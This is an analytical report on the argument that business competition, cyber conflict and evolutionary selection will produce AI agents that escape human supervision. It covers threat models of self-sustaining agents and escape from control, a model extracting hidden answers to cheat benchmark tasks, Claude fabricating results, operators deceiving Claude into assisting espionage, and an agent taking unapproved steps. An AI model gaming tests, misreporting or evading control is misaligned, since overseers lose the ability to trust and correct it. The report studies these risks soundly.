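# The argument that autonomous AI agents will inevitably emerge from cybersecurity and evolutionary pressures

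## What the argument claims

The argument, which comes from the field of AI safety, claims that competition and evolution will together produce AI systems that run outside human control, even if nobody wants them. Competition between businesses, and between the attackers and defenders of computer networks, rewards those who let software act without waiting for a person. Evolution, in the broad sense that covers anything people or programs copy with small changes, favours whatever leaves the most copies. The strongest versions of the argument add that no law, company policy or technical safeguard can prevent this outcome.

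Researchers have published parts of the argument since at least 2008. They differ a good deal in how much certainty they claim, and they do not always mean the same thing by "autonomous".

### Agents, open-weight models and worms

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model, a program that has learned its behaviour from data, to take a series of actions with software tools in pursuit of a goal. For example, an agent told to book a room for forty people might use a web browser and an email account, responding to each reply until it has the booking. A chatbot built on the same model is not an agent if it only answers one question and stops.

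A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that store what it has learned. Many commercial developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can cut off a customer or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A company can stop an agent that depends on its private model by refusing it service, but an agent with its own copy of an open-weight model needs only a powerful enough computer to keep running.

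A worm is malicious software that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025), researchers at the Australian National University, point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread around the world in 2017 and did more than 14 billion dollars of damage. Each was only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt. Neither was an AI agent, but both ran on other people's computers against the owners' wishes, so software can do this without being intelligent.

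### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Engineers use the word "autonomous" loosely. Watson and Scheidt (2005), in *Autonomous Systems*, call a system autonomous if it can change its behaviour in response to unanticipated events, so a robot vacuum cleaner that steers round a dropped shoe might qualify. One measure of autonomy for mobile robots, in Human-Robot Interaction's *Live Document*, is how long a person can neglect the machine. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The seven deadly myths of "autonomous systems"*, think that people who call such systems autonomous are often mistaken. The argument depends on whether a person could still stop the system, which none of these accounts settles.

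Supervision here means a human's practical ability to see what an agent does and to stop or correct it in time. Someone who sees an alarm an hour too late is not supervising in this sense. Supervision comes in degrees. A human "in the loop" must approve each action, while a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene.

An unsupervised agent pursues a goal set entirely by people, but nobody can step in while it works. For example, if a user tells a coding agent to fix a list of bugs, lets it install the fixes, and goes to bed, the agent is unsupervised until morning.

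A self-directed agent chooses goals or subgoals that its operators did not set or approve. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon and the agent opens three new email accounts to collect discounts for first-time customers. The agent is self-directed even if the traveller is watching the screen and stops it, because nobody asked for or agreed to the accounts.

A self-sustaining agent obtains its own computing power and keeps running without any willing human operator. The closest everyday example is a small web business. In *Autonomous systems are imminent*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) described a proposal for agents that would rent out storage space or server time, trade in bitcoins, and hire people through an online marketplace for occasional tasks that need a human. The agent would earn money for its designer, who is a willing operator. If the designer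 died and the agent kept collecting rent and paying for its own servers, it would be self-sustaining.

Software can easily have one of these properties without the others. An overnight coding agent can be unsupervised and perfectly obedient, and the orphaned web business might never do anything except rent out storage. So a survey showing that firms check their agents less often is evidence of reduced supervision, but very weak evidence that software will soon be running on servers that nobody gave it.

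### The six premises

Different authors supply different parts of the argument. Written out in full, it has six premises.

1. Removing supervision gives an advantage in business and in cyber conflict. A person who has to approve each step costs money and holds the agent to human speed.
2. Those who keep supervision lose ground, so its removal spreads. Their rivals work faster or cheaper, and they must follow or fall behind.
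3. People and programs copy AI systems with variations, and variants that persist become common. This is natural selection: copied variants that spread faster become more common, whether or not anyone intends it.
4. Freedom from human control helps a variant persist. An agent that its owner cannot easily switch off has longer in which to leave copies.
5. Such agents can keep themselves running. They can rent or break into machines, and replace the copies they lose.
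6. Nobody can stop this everywhere and for good.

Premises 1 and 2, the claims about competition, concern what people choose to do. By themselves, they imply only that agents will run unsupervised. A bank whose trading agent works too fast for anyone to check each trade still owns the agent, pays for its servers, and can choose not to restart it the next day.

Premises 3 and 4 are about populations of AI systems, and their plausibility depends heavily on what determines which systems are copied. If customers decide which agents to keep, they may prefer obedient ones, and freedom from control would then make an agent less likely to be kept. Boudry and Friederich make this objection in *The Selfish Machine* and compare selection by customers to the domestication of animals. Premise 4 is much more plausible where survival and spread alone determine which systems multiply.

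The six premises do not explicitly include the claim that agents will set their own goals. An agent could slip out of human control through neglect, as the orphaned web business does. But many versions of the argument include the assumption that agents will try to escape control. This assumption is based on instrumental goals, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any other goal. Omohundro (2008) called the tendencies to pursue such goals "drives" and argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have them unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

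Premise 5 is a technical claim, and researchers can test parts of it by experiment. Whether it is true may change from year to year as models improve and defenders fix the weaknesses an agent would need to exploit.

The claim that nobody can stop this is much stronger, because it covers every place, all future time and several ways of stopping something. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) describes three points at which people could deal with a harmful system: before anyone creates it, early in its deployment, or after it has gained significant resources. It compares such systems to forest fires, which are fairly easy to put out at the start and can be extremely hard to contain once they have grown. The comparison explains why a late response might fail, but it also means that people could fail to prevent some harmful systems and still contain them.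 To establish premise 6, one would have to show that some agents get past all three points and that nobody ever stops them afterwards.

### How large a conclusion, and how firm

"Autonomous agents will emerge" could mean that at least one such agent will exist, that they will become common, or that they will dominate. The first claim is trivial for unsupervised agents, since anyone who leaves an agent to work overnight makes it true. It is a serious claim for self-sustaining agents, but it needs only a small part of the argument. If such agents can keep themselves running, one person releasing one, on purpose or through carelessness, is enough to make the claim true, even if no market rewards the agent and no population of agents evolves.

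For one agent to become many, agents must multiply faster than people remove them. Competition among their makers or selection among the agents themselves could cause this. Agents could become common without coming close to dominating. Omohundro described an internet "plagued by viruses, worms, bots" in 2013, yet people kept using it to run banks and hospitals. Agents would dominate if those outside human control held so much of the world's computing power, money or infrastructure that people no longer set the direction of events. They would have to win contests for resources against people and the supervised AI systems that people would surely use to defend themselves.

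Whatever its size, the conclusion has a weaker version, in which the outcome happens unless people act, and a stronger one, in which it happens whatever people do. Writers use "inevitable" for both. A Washington Post article that Omohundro quotes uses it in the weaker sense: "a robotic arms race seems inevitable unless nations collectively decide to avoid one".

The weaker reading can still be alarming, because "unless people act" could mean anything from installing a routine security update to getting every major power to keep a treaty. If the action required is one that governments have never managed, the outcome may be very likely. But action could still prevent it, so a reader who thinks the outcome probable has a reason to work on the treaty, unlike one who thinks it certain.

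The claim of inevitability also needs a date, because nobody can check a prediction that something will happen "eventually". Omohundro was more specific than most. He wrote in 2013 that we should expect very powerful autonomous systems "within the next decade or so", but he meant systems that people would design and deploy, and he gave no date for their escape from human control.

### Who has made the argument, and how strongly

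Omohundro (2013) gave an early full statement of the competitive half of the argument in the preprint *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*. He argued that military and economic pressures were driving the rapid development of autonomous systems. The *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published the paper the next year, and it became the journal's most downloaded paper, according to Omohundro (2014) in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*.

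Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, added the evolutionary half of the argument. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that competition would lead companies and militaries to hand decisions to AI agents, and that selection would then favour agents that spread in ways that harm humans.

Dubber and Lazar applied the argument to cyber conflict in 2025. They worry that the makers of military AI cyber agents could lose control of them. These agents are fully autonomous, and they plan and carry out cyber operations for a state.

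In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher published the evolutionary version of the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote that AI systems able to undergo Darwinian evolution "may soon emerge". They distinguished cases in which humans control reproduction from cases in which selection arises without them.

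Omohundro and Hendrycks claim that harm from autonomous AI is likely, but not certain. Omohundro writes in his abstract that autonomous systems are "likely" to behave harmfully unless people design them very carefully. Most of his remedies are ways to do that, beginning with limited systems that engineers can mathematically prove safe. Hendrycks is firm that Darwinian selection will apply to AI systems, but he writes only that it "could" lead to bad outcomes. He describes the most complete loss of control in a story that he labels hypothetical and "far from certain". He also allows that global coordination could thwart natural selection, though he calls the coordination required "unprecedented".

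The word "inevitable" does appear in the other two cases, but for narrower claims than a reader might expect. Dubber and Lazar call the development of military cyber agents inevitable and argue that an international ban would not prevent it. In this report's terms, they claim that one kind of unsupervised agent will exist whatever people do. They describe catastrophe as a credible path rather than an inevitable one, and they recommend measures to make it less likely and to limit the damage. They also reported that, as of 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this type.

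In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Luc Steels, one of the 2026 paper's three authors, called it inevitable that AI development will "eventually, and probably soon" draw on the power of evolution. Developers could do that while still controlling which systems reproduce, as breeders do with dogs. His co-author Eörs Szathmáry said that AI might replace or dominate humans "if we fail to act". In July the three answered a critic in *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), where they asked for "restrained confidence" in any speculation about timing but called for immediate regulation.

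Press coverage has been less careful with the distinction. The headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* included the word "inevitable", but the article itself described the study as "a warning, not a prediction". The article's description is better, because none of these authors argues that self-sustaining agents will come to dominate regardless of what people do. Defending that claim would require combining Dubber and Lazar's confidence that states will build such agents with the evolutionary account of how they might spread, and then showing that every attempt to stop them must fail.

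## Why businesses remove human supervision

A business has a reason to let an AI agent work alone when the person checking it is the slowest part of the job. Omohundro's main example was high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells shares and a few milliseconds can decide who gets the better price. A trader who had to approve each order would lose nearly every trade to rivals' software. Auction sniping, in which bidders wait until the last moments of an online auction to bid, also leaves no time for human approval. Omohundro thought the pressure was even stronger in military conflict, including cyber warfare.

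Few businesses compete over milliseconds, though. A law firm can usually wait an hour for a partner to read a contract. The argument applies to the rest of the economy only if ordinary office work comes under similar pressure.

### Why review becomes the slowest step

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern (2016) uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain why businesses might remove human supervision. When engineers speed up one step of a process, the steps they leave alone take up a larger share of the total time. If a person accounts for half the time each trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed.

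Suppose an agent takes 50 minutes to write a piece of software and a programmer takes 10 minutes to review it. Skipping the review would save about 17 percent of the total time. If next year's agent writes the same software in 5 minutes, the review takes up 10 of the 15 minutes, and a rival that skips it can finish three jobs in the time this firm needs for one. When agents get faster but review takes just as long, waiting for it puts a firm at a greater disadvantage.

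Omohundro adds that once a company has built an agent, another copy costs little more than the computing power to run it. But if each agent needs a person's attention, running ten times as many agents takes ten times as many supervisors. He expected "automated business arms races" in which the systems that need the least human help spread fastest.

In some tasks, human review eventually makes the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Most business tasks have less fixed rules and less clear results than chess, so a firm may take much longer to find out whether its reviewers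 help.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than "tool AIs", which only give people information or advice. An AI system learns better if it can choose what to look at, how long to compute and what data to collect next. An agent can behave like a tool by taking no actions, so with enough data the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. These are reasons to build agents, but only the argument about speed and cost bears on supervision. Engineers can let a model choose its own training examples and still approve everything it does outside the laboratory.

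Gwern writes that regulation or fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". The forum post *AGI isn't just a technology* relies on his essay but draws a stronger conclusion, in a section headed "Agency seems inevitable".

### When a review is worth its cost

A firm that cares only about money should pay for a review if the review prevents more loss than it costs. On average, that means:

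catch rate × failure rate × loss > cost of review

Suppose a firm pays $10 to have a person review each job an AI agent does. Reviewers catch 80 percent of failures, and each failure they miss costs the firm $1,000. If the agent fails on 5 percent of jobs, a review saves an average of 0.8 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $40, so the firm should keep reviewing. If a better model fails on only 1 percent, a review saves $8, and the firm loses an average of $2 on each one. Review breaks even at a failure rate of 1.25 percent. Better agents can therefore be enough to end review, even at a firm with no competitors, and in this example nobody is worse off.

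The result changes if the firm bears only part of the loss. Suppose it pays a fifth, because most of the damage falls on customers whose data leaks. At a failure rate of 5 percent, a review is still worth $40 to society but only $8 to the firm, which drops it because it costs $10. The firm would keep reviewing only if the agent failed more than 6.25 percent of the time. Between 1.25 and 6.25 percent, it saves money by dropping reviews that are worth more to society than they cost, unless the law requires them.

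Competition can raise the cost of review above the $10 for the reviewer's time, because some customers may leave for a faster rival while they wait. If these lost sales add $35 per job, review costs more than it saves, even when the agent fails 5 percent of the time and the firm bears the whole loss.

Businesses are most likely to keep human review where failures are rare but very expensive. An agent that makes large bank transfers might fail only once in 10,000 jobs. If each failure costs $10 million, a review that catches the same 80 percent of failures saves an average of $800 per job.

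But firms can badly misjudge these numbers. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when its software malfunctioned. He finds this unsurprising, because no profitable firm in that business could afford to have many people checking trades, and without them it is hard to find the problem before the losses mount. Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent the loss, since it bore the loss itself, but a firm that has never had a particular disaster can easily treat its probability as zero.

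### Review at a company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence of a review bottleneck comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a twelve-month goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the product.

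The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end AI tools were writing about 90 percent of them. AI accounted for only part of the increase. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that adopting and using the tools multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of developers reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. The company closed the gap mostly by having software do the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. Human reviewers also left fewer written comments, on about 39 percent of pull requests at first and about 21 percent at the end. Late in the period, the company began letting software approve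 some changes automatically.

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. In terms of the formula, they could count the reviews the company no longer paid for but only some of the losses that followed.

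The study is good evidence that human review becomes a bottleneck when agents write the code, but much weaker evidence that firms which keep reviewing lose ground to firms which stop. The pressure came from an executive's target, and the study has no data on competitors. The company was also unusually keen to adopt AI tools and set no limit on spending on them, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound. Programmers elsewhere also complain that review is a bottleneck. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites a post called "AI Code Review Is the New Bottleneck", though it also cites one that calls dropping human review a fallacy.

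### How much freedom users give their agents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic sells the agent and gains if customers let it run for longer, so its choice of what to publish deserves some suspicion, but few other companies have released comparable figures.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9 percent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for beginners. They had moved from approving the agent's actions beforehand to monitoring it and stepping in when needed.

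The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, the top 0.1 percent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that 73 percent had some form of human involvement and that only 0.8 percent were irreversible. Claude made these judgements from limited information. Humans were involved in 67 percent of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest ones.

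People can approve an AI agent's actions without checking them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic also had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands. They did worse as they grew tired of the prompts, blocking about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

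If the $10 review in the example caught 13.6 percent of failures, it would be worth only $6.80 per job for an agent that fails 5 percent of the time, so a firm would do better to drop it. On the same assumptions, the automated check would be worth $44.50 per job. Adding a person to the check would be worth only about 28 cents more, because the testers caught only 6 commands that the check allowed.

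These results probably make human supervision look worse than it is. The testers worked on code that was not their own, in an environment set up for the study, and had less to lose than an employee would. Clicking a permission prompt also takes far less time and thought than a proper review. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the whole plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. People seem to supervise much better when they are asked a few important questions than many trivial ones.

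In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its plans, instead of asking the user. The company says that teams and businesses using this mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, but these customers chose to adopt it and may differ from the rest in other ways. One of them, the self-driving company Nuro, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the results in the morning. If nobody is awake to step in, the agents work unsupervised, though people still decide whether to use what they produce.

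### How often agents fail

The case for dropping review depends on how reliable agents are. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete with a given reliability. METR put the 50 percent time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at nearly five hours. This means that the model should succeed at about half of the tasks that would take an expert that long, not that it can work alone for five hours.

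METR's original chart, published in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months. They now double roughly every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks in January, the results generally stayed within the earlier margins of error.

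A 50 percent horizon is a poor guide to when a firm can stop checking an agent's work. The agent fails half the time on tasks of that length, and in the example a review would be worth $400. METR also publishes horizons at 80 percent reliability, where a review would still be worth $160. Before it stops checking, the firm in the example needs an agent that succeeds 98.75 percent of the time, and agents reach that level only on much shorter tasks. But if the 50 percent horizon keeps doubling, the tasks that agents can do almost perfectly will probably get longer too.

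The measurements have become less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. A firm that relies on automatic tests could easily count cheating as success and conclude that it no longer needs reviewers.

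Most of METR's tasks have also been ones that a computer can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that progress continued on tasks with checkable answers, but that models remained weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scores 12 percent on their benchmark of demanding professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. They built it to be hard, so it is not a guide to how often agents fail at routine work.

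In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows agents managing much shorter tasks in practice than METR's chart suggests. If he is right, firms will need human reviewers for longer than the chart implies. But firms could still remove reviewers from short, routine jobs with checkable answers, and a large firm has thousands of those jobs.

### Whether firms profit from keeping control

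*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputes the idea that competition favours firms with less control over their AI. It argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take time to change how they work, and that poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be good business. Control, in the paper's sense, includes auditing a system, monitoring it for unusual behaviour and limiting its permissions, as well as having a person approve each action.

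Survey data offers some support, though it suggests that adoption is gradual. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June. Among firms with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent were scaling up AI agents in at least one part of the business, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller firms, the figure stayed at 22 percent. Adoption within firms was also limited, with 10 percent of respondents reporting that they were scaling agents in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing.

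The share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Competition can force every firm to adopt a technology without making any of them richer, so this does not necessarily mean that agents give firms little advantage. If all firms deliver faster, their customers may get most of the benefit.

Tinkoff and colleagues also looked at 92 "high performers", respondents who attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. In most business functions, their organisations were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents. They were also more likely to have decided when a human needs to check a model's output and to guard against unauthorised or unintended actions. The firms that report the largest gains therefore tend to use agents more widely and control them more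 deliberately. The figures are self-reported and cannot show that control caused the gains, since well-run firms may be better both at controlling AI and at profiting from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor give strong reasons to think that firms will want obedient and reliable agents, but much weaker reasons to think that people will keep supervising them. First, a firm profits only from preventing losses that it bears itself, so a firm that pays a fifth of the damage will still buy too little control. Second, the most profitable form of control may not involve people. Anthropic's automated check and the AI reviewer at the company that He and colleagues studied are both forms of control, but both replaced human attention. A firm that works out when a human needs to check an agent's output also learns when it can skip the human check.

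### Bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubted that the economy would need general-purpose agents with lasting goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that a collection of AI services could provide even superhuman abilities. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, then stop. A city that wanted a bridge could buy a design from one service, have another check it for weaknesses, and hire builders only after its own engineers approved the plan.

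Gwern writes in his essay that people want to be at their destination, not to get good advice about which route to drive. If a person has to carry each service's output to the next one, that person slows the process down, and a firm that connects the services with software will be faster. A planning service might even recommend connecting them this way. *Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI asked for the best plan must consider all its owner's resources, and the most capable of these may be the AI itself, acting as an agent.

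Drexler did not deny that agents could be dangerous. A comment in the forum discussion *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he wrote that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated". The replies to him make a convincing case for removing people from the links between services, since every human handover takes time. But a chain of services can run without a person and still stop when the bridge design is ready, leaving the customer to decide what to order next. Drexler's argument therefore gives little reason to expect supervision during a task, though it does give good reason to doubt that customers need agents that keep working once the task is done.

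### The kind of autonomy that businesses want

The economic pressure mainly produces unsupervised agents. It is strongest where jobs are numerous, delay is expensive, and failures do little damage or are easy to reverse, as in much programming. It is weaker where a single failure could ruin the firm. Anthropic has made its automated check the default but still recommends that a person review the agent's actions before high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

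Businesses have mixed reasons to want self-directed agents. Human review slows down an agent that asks permission for every subgoal, so customers will pay for one that works out the intermediate steps alone. But they also want it to take steps they would have approved. A traveller might be pleased with a cheaper flight and never learn that the agent opened three email accounts to get it.

A business has almost no reason to want a self-sustaining agent. The designer in Omohundro's argument copies an agent to make more money, but an agent that spends its earnings on its own servers and ignores its owner earns the designer nothing. The owner of a profitable agent wants to be able to switch it off, sell it or replace it with a better one. Competition could still help create a self-sustaining agent by accident, because a company with ten thousand agents that nobody watches is more likely to lose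 track of one than a company with ten.

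## Why cyber attackers and defenders remove human supervision

Intruders in a computer network plan around the owner's delays, unlike customers, who may simply go elsewhere if a firm takes an hour to approve an AI agent's work. Intruders want to steal or destroy something before the owner's staff can throw them out, so each side gains by acting faster than the other can react. If attackers let AI agents work without waiting for a person, defenders who do wait will lose more often.

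### What a delay costs the defender

A simple model puts numbers on this argument. Let m be the average time an attack takes, and assume that an attack is just as likely to finish in the next minute however long it has been running (an exponential distribution). A defender who responds after a delay d then acts first with probability:

e^(−d/m)

Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to read an alert, decide that it is real and disconnect the affected machine. If attacks take an hour on average, the analyst stops 61 percent of them. If AI agents cut the average to 5 minutes, the analyst stops 0.25 percent. Software that disconnects the machine automatically after 10 seconds would stop 97 percent of the five-minute attacks.

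Faster analysts would not solve the problem, because a defender has to respond within about 32 seconds to stop 90 percent of attacks that take five minutes. That is barely enough time for a person to read the alert.

Some attacks in this model finish almost at once, but real attacks rarely do because they consist of several steps. If an attack has ten steps of equal average length, the analyst stops 97 percent of one-hour attacks but almost no five-minute attacks. Human response therefore works well while attacks are much slower than the analyst, but fails abruptly once they are faster.

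The model also assumes that an alarm goes off as soon as the attack begins. If the software recognises only half of all attacks, a 10-second response stops about 48 percent of attacks that take five minutes. Detection can be much worse. When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, let AI agents attack a test copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing they did.

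### How fast attacks have become

Mandiant, a part of Google Cloud that investigates break-ins for clients, publishes a yearly figure for the average time between the release of a patch for a software flaw and the first attack that uses the flaw. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at minus 7 days for 2025, which means that, among flaws that attackers used, the first attack came an average of a week before the patch.

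This is a weaker argument for automation than it seems, because defenders cannot install a patch that does not exist yet. Quick patching helps against attackers who arrive later. For example, at least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patches came out in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from Rapid7, another security vendor, instead measures the time until a flaw appears on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5. At that pace, a person has time to approve a patch, but not to spend weeks testing it.

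Kutscher also reports a much larger change. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then hand over their access to another group, which may demand a ransom. The median time before the handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But the first group did this by installing the second group's tools during the break-in, which does not require AI. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

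Another of Mandiant's figures suggests that defenders often lose more time noticing intruders than waiting for human approval. The median intruder in 2025 was in the network for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 days the year before. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. A company that takes two weeks to notice an intruder gains almost nothing by saving 30 minutes on approval. However, companies probably do not call Mandiant about attacks they stop within minutes, so its figures may make defenders look slower than they are.

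Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attack in which criminals using AI went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If three hours were the average, an analyst who acted 30 minutes after the alert would be in time to stop 85 percent of attacks. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends that agents watch the network overnight and that people decide what to do the next morning. With the same average, an analyst who acted eight hours after the alert would stop only 7 percent of attacks.

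### Whether agents can attack alone

Attackers can remove the human operator only if an agent can work without one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates models' time horizon, at 80 percent reliability, for tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded that trend.

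AISI does not know whether these two models mark a new trend. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI can no longer use its tests to find where the model would fail. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

These estimates measure how much work an agent can do alone, but are a poor guide to how quickly it attacks. An agent with an eight-hour horizon might finish in ten minutes or take two days. The estimates are therefore evidence that attackers do not need an operator, but they do not give a value for m.

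AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which the agent starts with a foothold and has to complete a whole attack. On one range, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Nobody defends these networks, though, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

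In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best models in cyber skills by 6 to 10 months. The gap has since narrowed, although AISI warns that open-weight models may not match the best models' latest jump. Attackers who use open-weight models don't have to worry that a developer will cut off their access.

### An espionage campaign that kept human approval

The best-documented attack by AI agents involved more human supervision than people commonly assume. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack by a group the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and discovered in September 2025 that it was using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

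The operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests. Groups of agents then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they found. At peak, the agents made several requests per second. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

But a human operator still had to approve the agents' work before they moved from exploring a network to breaking in, used stolen passwords to go further, or took the final set of data. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. Review took only about 3 or 4 percent of the time, so skipping it would hardly have made the attack faster. One operator could have supervised about 25 such attacks at once.

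The attackers also had a reason to keep checking Claude's work, because it often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models. It also recommends those models for defence, so it has an interest in how people interpret the case. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that the attackers had to build their own software around Claude. It adds that the agents exploited ordinary gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and did not make strong security controls obsolete.

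In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the method had since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. An analysis of 832 accounts Anthropic had banned also found that attacks were becoming more autonomous. But people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data in the cases Anthropic described in September. These were its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

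Attackers have thus given up supervising most steps, but they have kept control of the decisions that matter most to them. They may well give up more control. If next year's agents did the same work in 10 minutes, a 10-minute review would take up half of the total time. Attackers also have less to fear from an agent's mistakes than a business does, because the victim suffers most of the damage. They still have to worry about mistakes that alert the victim or reveal who they are.

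### What security chiefs say

Security chiefs disagreed about human approval at the RSAC 2026 Conference, a large security industry event in March. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* quotes Francis deSouza of Google Cloud, who said that having a human in the loop on many defensive processes was "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". Google Cloud sells the automated defences that would replace human reviewers.

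Two of its potential customers partly agreed. Emma Smith, head of security at the phone company Vodafone, said that a human in the loop was not a long-term solution for large-scale operations. She also cited reliability, saying that Vodafone relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour. Shaun Khalfan, her counterpart at PayPal, said his company had already stopped using human-led defences in "some high-confidence use cases".

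David Boda of Nationwide, a British building society, would not let an AI agent lead his defences today. But he considers it part of his job to make that possible, because organised crime will start using the technology if it spreads. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx, a security vendor, said that many organisations were not mature enough to manage more staff, let alone to have AI control their security.

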